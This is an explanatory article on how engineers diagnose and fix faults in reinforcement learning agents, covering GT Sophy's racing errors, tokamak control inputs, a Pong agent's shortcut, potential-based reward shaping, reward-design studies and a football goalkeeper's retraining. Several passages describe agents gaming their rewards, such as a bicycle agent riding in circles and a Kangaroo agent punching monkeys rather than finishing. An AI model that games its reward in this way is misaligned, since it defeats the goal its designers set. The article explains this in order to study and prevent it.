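These tests were part of a longer selection process. The engineers first filtered the saved policies by measures such as lap time and collisions, then tested the rest in a set of prepared situations. A committee studied the rankings, plots and videos and picked a few candidates, which raced each other in a round-robin tournament. Test drivers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, then raced against the best of them, and the drivers' impressions counted in the final decision. This is a good use of experts, since a test driver can say that a car is unpleasant or too easy to race against without knowing anything about its network.

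### From an incident to a cause

The repairs followed much the same procedure, which would also suit agents that do something other than race. The first step is to reproduce the error. The engineers could not ask Yamanaka to repeat his pass several hundred times, but they could repeat it in simulation with another car in his place. Repetition shows whether the agent makes the error regularly or made it only once. Varying one condition, such as the gap to the car ahead, helps to show what triggers the error. The old agent should fail the test, because otherwise a new agent's success is little evidence that the error has been fixed.

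The next step is to inspect two separate records, one of what the agent did and one of what it had practised. The race logs were enough to explain the spin because they included the moment when one policy replaced the other. But they would not have been enough to explain the slow pursuit, because a race log does not show how rarely the agent had met that situation in training.

Neither record proves that a network relies on a particular input. A direct check would be to run the 60-metre test normally, then repeat it with the "car ahead" signal switched off and the measured distance unchanged. If the car went faster with the signal off, the signal had been holding it back. Sony AI does not describe the analysis behind its conclusion. Some newer tools search for causes more systematically. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and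 colleagues, 2025) presents a method that adds random disturbances to a policy's actions, observes the effect on its total reward, and fits a simplified causal model to the results. The researchers used it to find biases and failure modes in policies for tasks including robot table tennis.

Engineers need to know the cause of an error before they can sensibly choose what to change. Fixing the spin required a new architecture because two parts of the agent did not fit together, while fixing the slow pursuit required different inputs and more practice. In each case, a plausible fix for the symptom, such as a rule against braking on straights, would have left the cause in place and might have caused a crash elsewhere.

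After changing the agent, the team has to retrain it and repeat the tests. The old weights generally don't fit a new set of inputs or a new network shape. There are ways to adapt a trained network to such changes, but Wurman and colleagues typically trained from scratch. Training an agent that could drive in traffic took 7 to 12 days on 21 PlayStations, so only 9 to 15 such runs would fit into 111 days if done one after another. The team could run several at once, but the time and hardware each run requires are a strong reason to make many changes together.

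### Who and what deserves the credit

The drivers exposed the faults mostly by racing. Wurman and colleagues publish remarks that five of the human drivers made after the July events, largely about how fast the agent was and what they had learned from it. None of the five mentions the policy switch, the slow pursuit or the braking. They may have said more in private, since published remarks tend to be polite, but the engineers describe diagnosing the faults from tests, logs and training data.

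Experts also contributed to training more directly. A retired competitive driver helped the team identify a few situations on each track that were likely to decide a race, which the engineers turned into training scenarios. Test drivers and race stewards judged some earlier policies much too aggressive, which affected how the team penalised collisions.

It is harder to tell which changes led to the win in the rematch. Besides making the three repairs, the team adjusted other training settings. For example, the algorithm now added up seven steps of reward, rather than five, before relying on its own estimate of future reward. The agent's total rose by 34 points, 20 from Sarthe and 14 from the other two tracks. Sarthe counted double, so the agent gained more in finishing positions on the other two tracks, where it had already been winning. This suggests that the improvement was broad and did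 not come only from fixing three faults at Sarthe, though three races are too few to make much of this.

Wurman and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one element of a system and measure the effect. These showed that scenario training and the reward for passing, among other things, were important. None restored the "car ahead" signal or the pair of policies, so, as with Pajkatt's item build, no comparison shows how much either repair helped.

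### Adding an input: the drifting plasma current

Sony's engineers removed an input that the agent was misusing. In other cases, the agent lacks a quantity that an expert would consider essential. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case in nuclear fusion research. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. The agent set the voltages of 19 magnetic coil circuits in the TCV tokamak in Lausanne ten thousand times a second, using 92 sensor measurements and a description of the desired plasma.

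With earlier agents of this kind, the electric current flowing through the plasma would settle near its target and stay there without reaching it. Conventional controllers have long corrected such persistent errors by responding to both the present error and its integral, the sum of the errors so far. If the current stays slightly too low, the integral keeps growing, and so does the correction.

The agent's network could not add up past errors because it was feed-forward, so its output depended only on its inputs at that moment. Two histories that ended in the same measurements would produce the same action, even if the current had been too low for a second in one and correct until just then in the other. Training could not fix this, because the network had no record of past errors.

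Tracey and colleagues could have used a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, but thought it more likely to overfit to the simulator, that is, to learn its quirks. Instead they calculated the average error themselves and gave it to the agent as an extra input:

*e̅ₜ* = (*e₁* + *e₂* + … + *eₜ*) / *t*

Here *eᵢ* is the difference between the measured and desired plasma current at step *i*. Tracey and colleagues chose the average over the plain sum because it keeps the numbers in a convenient range for the network. However, an average levels off under a constant error, while a sum would keep growing and cause an ever stronger correction. The average also responds slowly late in a run, since after one second each new measurement has a weight of one in ten thousand. They mention a version that gives more weight to recent errors.

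They compared agents with and without the new input on a task with a constant target, training each kind three times. The input considerably reduced the lasting error in the current but slightly increased errors in the plasma's shape. The paper's best-known figure, an improvement of up to 65 per cent in shape accuracy, comes from changes to the reward, not this input.

The comparison also took place only in simulation, and another of the paper's improvements did not carry over to the real machine. An agent with a modified reward cut the simulated shape error from 0.35 to 0.18 centimetres, but on TCV its error was 0.86 centimetres, compared with 0.70 for the agent it was meant to improve on. The case for the average-error input is still fairly strong, because there is a clear reason why the old network could not do the job, but its benefit has not been measured on a real plasma.

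### Removing an input: the wrong paddle in Pong

An engineer can delete a misleading input only after finding it, which is difficult when a network takes in raw pixels. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents whose inputs and decisions people can read. The system first turns the screen into a list of objects with positions and other properties, then calculates relations such as the distance between two objects. A small network learns to act on these, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

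They tried it on Pong, the video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The tree for one decision compared the height of the agent's paddle with that of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball. In a sample of play, the correlation between the height of the opponent's paddle and that of the ball was 99.6 per cent. The opponent's paddle may even have been a better guide than the ball itself, because the ball flickers on the screen.

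The researchers tested this interpretation of the tree by making the enemy invisible while it kept playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play, as did the scores of ordinary agents trained on pixels. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's decision, had not revealed this weakness. They marked the ball and both paddles, much as one would expect from an agent that understood the game.

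Deleting the enemy from the agent's list of objects and retraining produced an agent that could play with the enemy visible or hidden. On ordinary Pong, the new agent scored 17.5, against 17.2 for the version without human guidance. That difference is well within the variation between runs, so the ordinary score alone would not have shown the fault or the repair.

A Pong player who can't read a decision tree could have suggested the decisive test, which is to hide or freeze the opponent and see whether the agent can still hit the ball. In the experiment, though, the researchers themselves acted as the experts and removed whatever they considered unimportant. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a readable design permits than of how well outside experts would use it.

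The group's later paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), presents a large collection of such tests, made by altering Atari games in ways that should mostly make them easier or leave the difficulty unchanged. In one version of Pong, the enemy stands still after returning the ball. The score of one standard agent, DQN, fell from 19 to −15, and that of another, PPO, fell from 18 to −15. When more than 120 people tried altered versions of 15 games, their scores rose clearly on 13.

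The concept-based agents lost the least overall, about 20 per cent, but agents that received lists of objects still did badly on most changes to how a game played. Readable inputs were not the only protection, since IMPALA, which learned from pixels, fell only from 9 to 6 against the motionless enemy. Describing the world in human terms makes a bad shortcut easier to find and delete, but an agent can still learn one from human concepts.

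### When changing the inputs cannot help

Adding an input works only if the quantity is available while the agent is acting. Tracey and colleagues chose the plasma current partly because its error is easy to calculate. The plasma's shape is harder to obtain because nobody can measure it directly, so a separate program has to estimate it from magnetic readings. An expert may correctly identify an error using hindsight, or something that no sensor records, and therefore have no input to suggest.

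A new input also doesn't help an agent that already has the information but has never needed to use it. In July, GT Sophy already had the exact distance to the car in front. Another measurement of that distance, however precise, would have changed little without training situations where the distance mattered.

The opposite risk is removing an input that the agent needs. The guided agent in Pong could manage without seeing its opponent because it learned shots that this particular opponent found hard to reach. Against a person, it would sometimes need to know where the other paddle was. In Boxing, Delfosse and colleagues removed several inputs, including the fighters' previous positions, and the average score was 69 with their guidance and 97 without it. People can be wrong about which information is irrelevant, and the only way to find out is to retrain the agent.

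Deleting an input can also fail because the agent can get the same information from other inputs. If an engineer removed the enemy's position in Pong but kept the distance between the paddles, the agent could work out the enemy's position from that distance and its own position. If the agent's input is pixels, there may be no separate input to delete, and the engineer would have to mask part of the image.

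An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from recordings of someone who could see what it cannot. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies such cases in Atari games, including a Pong demonstrator who keeps checking the score and the opponent's paddle. The demonstrator's choices depend on both, so a learner that cannot see them may credit an action with a success that came from the hidden circumstances. A learning method designed to allow for this did better than the standard one in all 12 games tested, but hiding the input was not enough by itself.

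Finally, the agent may use the right information well but pursue the wrong goal. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue her joey. Punching monkeys on the way earns more points, so agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch them. Delfosse and colleagues' agent already received the joey's position as an input, but it began to complete the level only after they changed the reward to encourage progress towards the joey.

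## Can an expert's judgement be written into the reward?

The change to the Kangaroo agent's reward was an example of reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide learning towards the real goal. Shaping is tempting because the real goal often gives an agent very little to learn from. The Dota bot, for example, progressed slowly when it learned from wins and losses alone. An expert who can recognise good play long before the game ends seems able to provide the missing feedback.

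### From a remark to a formula

Suppose a football coach watches a simulated team and says of one defender, "It should move up sooner." To turn this into reward, an engineer has to pick a quantity that the simulator can calculate, decide when it counts, and decide how large the reward should be relative to the reward for a goal. The coach didn't define "up" or "sooner", so the engineer might take "up" to mean the distance from the defender's own goal line and "sooner" to mean within three seconds of the team winning the ball.

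Every plausible formula allows behaviour the coach did not intend. If the defender earns reward for each moment it spends far up the pitch, it can stay there while the other team attacks. If it earns reward for each metre it runs forward once its team has the ball, it can earn more by standing as deep as possible beforehand. If it loses reward for every second it takes to reach the halfway line, it may leave an opponent unmarked to get there sooner. A human defender would know enough about football to avoid all of this, but the training algorithm receives only the reward.

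DeepMind (2020) calls such behaviour specification gaming and attributes it to how people specified the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. A better algorithm would therefore not prevent it and is, if anything, more likely to find the loophole.

### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. The agent needed very little advice to learn to balance. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes an agent that received the bicycle's tilt, the angle of the handlebars and how fast both were changing. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. Its only reward was a penalty for falling over, and after an average of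 about 500 falls it learned to stay up for 1,000 seconds. Randløv points out that the trainer doesn't need to know the right action in any situation, only which situations are good and which to avoid.

Riding to a goal is harder to learn this way. An untrained agent falls over often but may hardly ever reach a distant goal, so the researchers added a reward for riding towards it, with no penalty for riding away. Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), a set of lecture slides, quotes the result: the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

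On a circle of radius *r*, the point farthest from a goal outside the circle is 2*r* farther away than the nearest point. Each lap therefore included 40 to 100 metres of rewarded progress, followed by an equal retreat with no penalty. This made circling worthwhile, because the agent could repeat the lap for as long as it stayed upright but could reach the goal only once.

### A worked example

A task with three states, A, B and the goal, is enough to reproduce the problem. The agent starts in A and can step to B. From B it can step back to A or on to the goal. Reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the task. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ = 0.9. Going straight to the goal is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and moving between A and B forever is worth 0.

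An expert now remarks, correctly, that B is on the way to the goal, and an engineer adds a bonus of 3 for every step from A to B. Finishing is worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. But an agent that keeps returning to A collects the bonus on every other step, which is worth

3 + 0.9² × 3 + 0.9⁴ × 3 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 15.8

so the best policy is never to finish.

A smaller bonus of 2 would have been harmless, because finishing would be worth 11 and looping about 10.5. Looping becomes better when the bonus exceeds roughly 2.1, but this threshold depends on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, which gives distant rewards more weight, it falls to about 0.2. An engineer can calculate the threshold for three states, but not for a game of football.

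Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that is safe at any size. The engineer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives its usual reward plus

F = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Let Φ be 3 at B and 0 elsewhere. Stepping from A to B now adds 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 to the reward, and stepping back adds 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3. One lap is worth 2.7 + 0.9 × (−3) = 0, so looping forever is worth 0. The step from B to the goal earns 10 − 3 = 7, so finishing is worth 2.7 + 0.9 × 7 = 9.

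| Reward | Value of looping forever | Value of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0 | 9 |
| Plain bonus of 3 for A to B | 15.8 | 12 |
| Potential of 3 at B | 0 | 9 |

The same cancellation happens in any task. Over a run through states *s₀*, *s₁*, *s₂* and so on, the additions come to

[γΦ(*s₁*) − Φ(*s₀*)] + γ[γΦ(*s₂*) − Φ(*s₁*)] + γ²[γΦ(*s₃*) − Φ(*s₂*)] + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, multiplied by the same power of γ, so these terms cancel and only −Φ(*s₀*) remains. The agent cannot change the state it starts in, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change. For an agent starting in B, for example, finishing is worth 7 instead of 10 and looping is worth −3 instead of 0, so the difference is still 10. Because the differences between policies stay the same, nearly optimal policies also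 remain nearly optimal.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) note in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the cancellation leaves one term behind at the end of a task unless the final state has a potential of zero. If that potential isn't zero, a car that ended its run in a ditch beside the goal could keep the reward for having come close.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it, may alter the best policy unless the engineer knows more about how the task works. For the bicycle, the safe version of "ride towards the goal" would have been a potential that rises as the distance to the goal falls. The agent would then have lost as much by riding away from the goal on each circle as it gained by riding towards it.

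### What a potential can and cannot convey

A potential is a judgement about how good each position is, and experts are often good at making such judgements. The ideal potential is each state's value under perfect play, because it leaves the agent almost nothing to learn, but a rough estimate can be used instead. In one of the grid tasks that Klassen describes, each step earns a reward of −1 and about 80 per cent of moves go as intended, so a sensible potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which gives −25 for a square 20 steps away. In another task, the agent has to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rises with each flag collected.

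Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of how much future reward each action will bring. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that adding potential-based rewards produces the same updates as leaving the rewards alone and starting those estimates at the potential's values. The expert's judgement therefore gives the agent a better first guess, which its own experience then corrects.

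The same guarantee that lets the agent recover from a wrong first guess also prevents any potential from correcting a wrong reward. In Kangaroo, a potential that increased as the agent got closer to the joey might help it discover the rescue earlier. But if punching monkeys still earned more points in the long run, that would remain the best policy.

Before writing a formula, the engineer has to find out whether the expert is describing a means or an end. One way is to ask whether the expert would still object if the behaviour produced better results. The football coach would probably stop complaining about a deep defender if the team won more matches that way, so his remark is about means, and a potential suits it. A driving instructor who sees a car pass a cyclist with 20 centimetres to spare will object no matter how early the car arrives. Clearance from cyclists is therefore an end and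 belongs in the real reward, where it is supposed to change the best policy.

The theorem describes the best policies, which training on a hard task usually doesn't reach, so how much a potential helps in practice has to be tested separately. *Policy Invariance* tested its idea on small grids. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot. It found that the potential-based kind sped up learning only marginally but was much less sensitive to the scale of its terms. Likewise, in the three-state example, raising Φ(B) from 3 to 30 leaves finishing worth 9 and looping worth 0, while raising the plain bonus from 2 to 3 ruins the agent's behaviour. For an engineer who has to guess how large "sooner" should be, this tolerance may matter more than speed.

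### Advice about actions

Coaches often talk about actions, such as braking or passing, rather than how good a position is. Researchers have extended potentials to pairs of a state and an action, but *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) shows how advice can still cancel out. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two situations, and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action takes the agent from one situation to the other, and the agent repeats it there, the shaping reward for the first step is 1 − 1 = 0, ignoring discounting, so the agent gets no encouragement for doing what the expert wanted.

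Harutyunyan and colleagues let the expert write any bonus at all, R†, and had the agent learn a potential to match it. Alongside its ordinary value estimates, the agent learned a second set, Φ, using the negative of the expert's bonus as the reward. When such estimates settle, they satisfy, on average,

Φ(*s*, *a*) = −R†(*s*, *a*) + γΦ(*s′*, *a′*)

where *a* is the present action and *a′* the next one. Rearranged, this becomes

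γΦ(*s′*, *a′*) − Φ(*s*, *a*) = R†(*s*, *a*)

The left-hand side has the form of potential-based shaping, and the right-hand side is what the expert asked for.

The first test of the method used a 20 by 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and a bonus for every move right or down. An agent that received the bonus directly got worse during training because it found a way to keep collecting it. The agent with the learned potential did well and learned much faster than one without advice. In a second task, the agent moved a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 10,000 steps. With the best discount factor for each method, the agent averaged 9,982 steps by the end of training with the learned potential, 9,511 with the plain bonus and 5,115 with no advice.

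The paper claimed that the best policy would stay the same as long as Φ started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that this was wrong. Because Φ changes during training, the distortion in the agent's estimates at any moment depends on the current Φ, not its starting value. A simpler reason to doubt the claim is that once the learned potential reproduces the expert's bonus, the agent is in effect receiving that bonus, and an arbitrary bonus can change the best policy.

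The earlier experiments had not revealed the flaw because their advice was good. Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice on a four-square grid by rewarding the agent for moving away from the goal. With the original method, the agent never settled on the best route, even with more exploration. Adding the current Φ back whenever the agent chose an action fixed this, but the agent then learned more slowly with good advice than with none. Good advice made Φ more and more negative, so the correction subtracted more than the earlier shaping had added.

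Their replacement, called policy invariant explicit shaping or PIES, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns one set of values from the true reward and another from the advice, and chooses the action with the highest

Q(*s*, *a*) − ξΦ(*s*, *a*)

Here Q is the value learned from the true reward, and subtracting Φ favours the advised actions because Φ came from the negative of the bonus. The weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 over a set number of episodes, so the advice steers the agent early on, when it knows little, and has no influence at the end. PIES found the best route in the four-square grid despite the bad advice, and it sped up learning with good advice in the larger grid and the cart task.

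However, the researchers chose how fast to fade out the advice knowing how good it was. In the four-square grid, they faded bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. An engineer working with a real expert would not know which to choose. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises fixed schedules because they can waste effort on bad advice and underuse good advice.

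Guidance that changes during training remains a difficulty. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods, including some that learn rewards from people's preferences and some that use language models. Bahrpeyma writes that the established guarantee covers a fixed potential, while in current systems both the agent and the guidance change. Common engineering choices add complications, since a replay buffer, for example, may hold experience whose shaping reward came from a potential that has since changed. How fast guidance can change without destabilising the learner is still an open question.

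### How engineers design rewards

Potentials help only if engineers use them, and most engineers seem to design rewards by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, watch it and adjust the numbers. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), by Booth, Knox and colleagues, reports a survey of 24 experienced practitioners, 92 per cent of whom had designed their latest reward this way.

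Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people write reward functions. The participants came from four American research universities and had all used or studied reinforcement learning in some depth, so they resembled the engineer in a coaching project more than the domain expert. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty on each step. Its score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it was not hungry.

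Participants could choose the learning algorithm and its settings, but the reward consisted of only four numbers, one each for when the agent was hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. A reward of 1 whenever the agent was not hungry would have matched the score exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97 per cent of participants added some shaping.

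Fifty-three per cent submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts. Of the rewards, 83 per cent were valid when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47 per cent were valid when they were in opposite corners. A designer who checked the agent only in an easy layout could have missed the error.

One participant, P25, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. P25 chose rewards of 1 for neither, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and −1 for both. This ranking is sensible, and a domain expert might well have given the same one, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. That earns up to 0.3 × 200 = 60 points in an episode without eating, while a trip to the food risks thirst and a penalty on every step back to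 the water.

P25 graded how good each situation was, but the algorithm adds the grades up. Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent of participants graded situations like this, while only about 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate. P23 noticed that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. It failed when the food was far away.

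This suggests that it is a bad idea to use an expert's scores of situations, from −1 to 1, as rewards. The same scores might make a decent potential, because the agent would lose the credit for a good situation when it left that situation. The agent would still need a reward that measured the real aim.

Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to one learning algorithm. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had tried another version that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one algorithm, a reward that participant P20 discarded kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode during training, while the one P20 submitted kept it fed for about 0.2.

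In a larger computer experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them, first with γ = 0.99 and then with γ = 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. A reward that an engineer tunes while watching one version of an agent may therefore work badly for the next version. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help a particular algorithm learn. These results come from a single toy task, which limits how far the percentages apply elsewhere. But because the task was so simple and its true score so clear, the error rate gives little reassurance about harder tasks.

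Engineers designing a reward for driving have no true score to start from. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list some of what a good drive involves: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. They examined the rewards in 19 publications and judged that 13 clearly included shaping and another two arguably did. The shaping terms encouraged behaviour such as keeping to the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles, steering straight and not changing lanes.

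An instructor might teach any of these as a rule of thumb and expect the learner to recognise exceptions. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues summarise the textbook advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that designing driving rewards received too little emphasis and that conflicting objectives were difficult to combine.

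Knox and colleagues offer eight checks for a proposed reward, and a domain expert could help with several of them without knowing how the agent learns. One check is to take two drives, one of which people agree is clearly better, and see whether the reward gives that drive a higher total. Another is to ask what the expert cares about that the reward does not measure, because the agent's training will not take it into account.

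A third check is how much risk the reward tolerates. Suppose a reward gives 1 for arriving, −99 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. With a crash probability of *p*, the expected reward for setting out is (1 − *p*) − 99*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below 1 per cent. Even with a penalty 99 times the size of the reward, the agent would choose to drive if it crashed once in every 101 trips. An expert will certainly have an opinion on that crash rate, even without one on whether the penalty should be 99 or 9,999.

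### Marking bad behaviour

People may find it easier to point out bad behaviour than to anticipate it when writing a reward formula. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes another agent that went in circles, this time in a racing game, and suggests that a very small amount of feedback on its behaviour might have prevented the circling.

*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a method called ITERS. Training pauses at intervals, and the user watches the ten runs that score best under the current reward, since these are the most likely to show how the agent exploits the reward. The user marks any stretch of bad behaviour and explains what was wrong by pointing to an input feature, to the actions, or to a simple rule such as "more than five orders in a week".

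The user's explanation determines what the agent should learn from the example. The program makes 10,000 variations of each marked stretch, keeping what the user called important and randomising the rest. A neural network learns from these to predict how often the user has marked behaviour of that sort. Its prediction, multiplied by a number λ, becomes a penalty in the next round of training. Suppose a user marks an agent for spinning on the spot. If the user names the turning actions as important, the penalty applies to spinning anywhere, but if the user names the agent's position, the penalty might apply to being on that square.

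The researchers tried ITERS on three tasks, leaving something out of the reward in each. In a 5 by 5 grid, the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step forward, but could turn for free. Reaching a goal three steps away was worth 1 − 3 = −2, so the agent did better by spinning forever. Adding a potential could not have fixed this, because it doesn't change which policy is best, and spinning was the best policy under that reward. ITERS could fix it because its penalty is meant to change the best policy. In the other two tasks, the reward ignored lane changes on a highway and the cost of deliveries in a shop.

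With the right λ, the agents behaved much like ones trained on the complete reward. This took an average of 3 marks in the grid, about 4 in the shop and about 123 on the highway, where bad lane changes can happen in many more ways. These figures understate the work, because someone must also watch the runs that need no mark. At ten runs per round, the total is 500 runs each for the grid and the highway, which took 50 rounds, and 300 for the shop, which took 30.

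The engineer also has to choose the weight, λ, given to a complaint. In the grid, a λ of 0.1 worked best, 0.05 was too weak to fix the behaviour within 50 rounds, and 0.2 was slower, perhaps because it penalised good actions too. The highway needed a λ of 2. The researchers found these values by hand. The highway penalty was also a rule about means, much like those that Knox and colleagues criticise. It applied only when the car changed lanes more than twice in five steps, but a car swerving around an accident might need to change lanes three times.

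Above all, no person took part. Gajcin and colleagues simulated the user with a program that applied the intended rule and always gave the matching explanation. The experiment therefore shows that the method can turn accurate complaints into a better reward, but not how accurate people's complaints would be. Most of the game players' bug reports on the StarCraft II agent counted as false alarms. If ITERS users were wrong anywhere near as often, and their marks went straight into the reward, the agent would learn to avoid much harmless behaviour.

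## Does extra training on the failures experts find fix them?

An engineer can also leave the reward unchanged and have the agent practise the situation in which it failed. OpenAI and Sony AI both did this, but neither measured the effect of the extra practice separately. In *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) measured three such repairs one at a time, as well as their effects on the agent's existing skills.

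### A goalkeeper for a football game

Sestini and colleagues work at Electronic Arts, which makes the video game EA SPORTS FC 25. The game's built-in goalkeeper follows hand-written rules and tends to wait while a striker approaches. The researchers trained an agent to take over its positioning. The agent receives about 110 numbers describing the ball, its own movement, and the opponents and teammates nearest the goal, and it chooses where to move and how fast.

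A professional goalkeeper described situations that goalkeepers practise, and the engineers rebuilt them in the game as training scenarios. The engineers then asked how a real goalkeeper would act in each one and based the reward on the answers. The agent earns reward for catching or deflecting the ball and for staying near the line between the ball and the centre of the goal, and it loses reward for jerky movement.

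Rewarding a style of play is usually risky, but here the engineers had a good reason, because moving like a goalkeeper is part of the aim in a football game. The agent never tires, so it could save more shots by darting about in a way no human could sustain. Early versions beat the built-in goalkeeper fairly easily, but they twitched, which made them unconvincing and would have spoiled the fun.

A goalkeeper has little to do for most of a match, so the agent trained on scenarios instead, with 11 in the first phase, 18 in the second and 25 in the third. They ranged from a ball rolling slowly away from the goal to seven-a-side play. Each phase kept some scenarios from the one before to reduce forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill through training on something new. This can happen because all of a network's skills depend on the same weights, so a change that improves its play at corners can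 worsen its play against a lone striker.

The team also used 344 expert-written tests. Designers had written the first ones for the built-in goalkeeper. The team added a new test whenever someone evaluating the agent found a new problem. Each test sets the starting positions and speeds of the players and the ball, then checks a condition. In one, a striker threatens the right-hand post, and the goalkeeper passes the test if it moves towards that post.

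The new agent passed 91.5 per cent of the tests and the built-in goalkeeper passed 94 per cent, though the tests were first written for the built-in goalkeeper and favour it. On 2,000 varied shots that the new agent had not trained on, it succeeded 73.5 per cent of the time and the built-in goalkeeper 65.6 per cent.

A failure rate of 8.5 per cent means about 29 failed tests, and someone who knows football has to look at each one. Tests like the one with the right-hand post check how the goalkeeper moves rather than whether it stops the ball, so an agent that defends well in a different way can still fail them.

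### Three repairs

When professional goalkeepers or the studio's testers find a situation the agent handles badly, they turn it into a scenario for further training. Sestini and colleagues chose three especially hard scenarios and fixed the agent's handling of them one after another.

Each repair starts with new networks with random weights. Half of every training batch comes from fresh attempts at the failed scenario, and half comes from the replay buffer, which stores experience from earlier training. The new experience then goes into the buffer before the next repair begins. The method relies on an algorithm that can learn from records of what an earlier policy did. It can do this because each record includes the situation, the action, the reward and what happened next.

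The researchers then tested each version on the last phase of the original training and on all three failed scenarios, with 500 attempts at each. The table gives the percentage that succeeded.

| Tested on | Before repairs | After repair 1 | After repair 2 | After repair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training scenarios | 90.0 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 88.6 |
| Failed scenario 1 | 28.4 | 77.6 | 70.4 | 69.0 |
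| Failed scenario 2 | 13.8 | 0.1 | 60.4 | 49.2 |
| Failed scenario 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 14.0 |
| Average | 33.0 | 41.4 | 54.8 | 55.2 |

Every repair improved the scenario it targeted. Sestini and colleagues consider 14 per cent close to the best that can be expected on scenario 3, although the gain there looks poor.

The first repair also cut the agent's score in scenario 2 from 13.8 to 0.1 per cent. An engineer who checked only the repaired scenario and the original ones would have missed this drop, seeing just a large gain and a loss of two percentage points. The table does not include the repaired agents' scores on the 344 tests, which might have shown other losses of the same kind.

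The third repair gained about 14 points on its own scenario but lost 11 on scenario 2 and a little on scenario 1, so the average barely changed. Whether the repair was worth making depends on how often each situation comes up in real play, but a plain average weights them all equally.

The same question applies to the three repairs together. They raised success on the failed scenarios by an average of 30 points and lowered it on the original ones by 1.4. Let *p* be the share of play that consists of the failed scenarios, in equal parts. The repairs help overall if

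30*p* > 1.4(1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is above about 4.5 per cent. The drop of 1.4 points is small enough to be chance, in which case the repairs would be worth making at any *p*. But if it is real, and these situations are rare, the repaired agent would concede slightly more goals than the old one.

### Forgetting, or too little practice?

Sestini and colleagues suggest two reasons why performance on earlier scenarios declined. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network had learned. The other is loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn after long training. They also warn that the best behaviour in a new scenario may conflict with what the agent learned in an earlier one.

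The first two explanations don't fit this procedure easily. Each repair starts with fresh networks, which have no old skills to overwrite and no long history of training. They have to learn the old skills from the store, and may not get enough examples to do it well.

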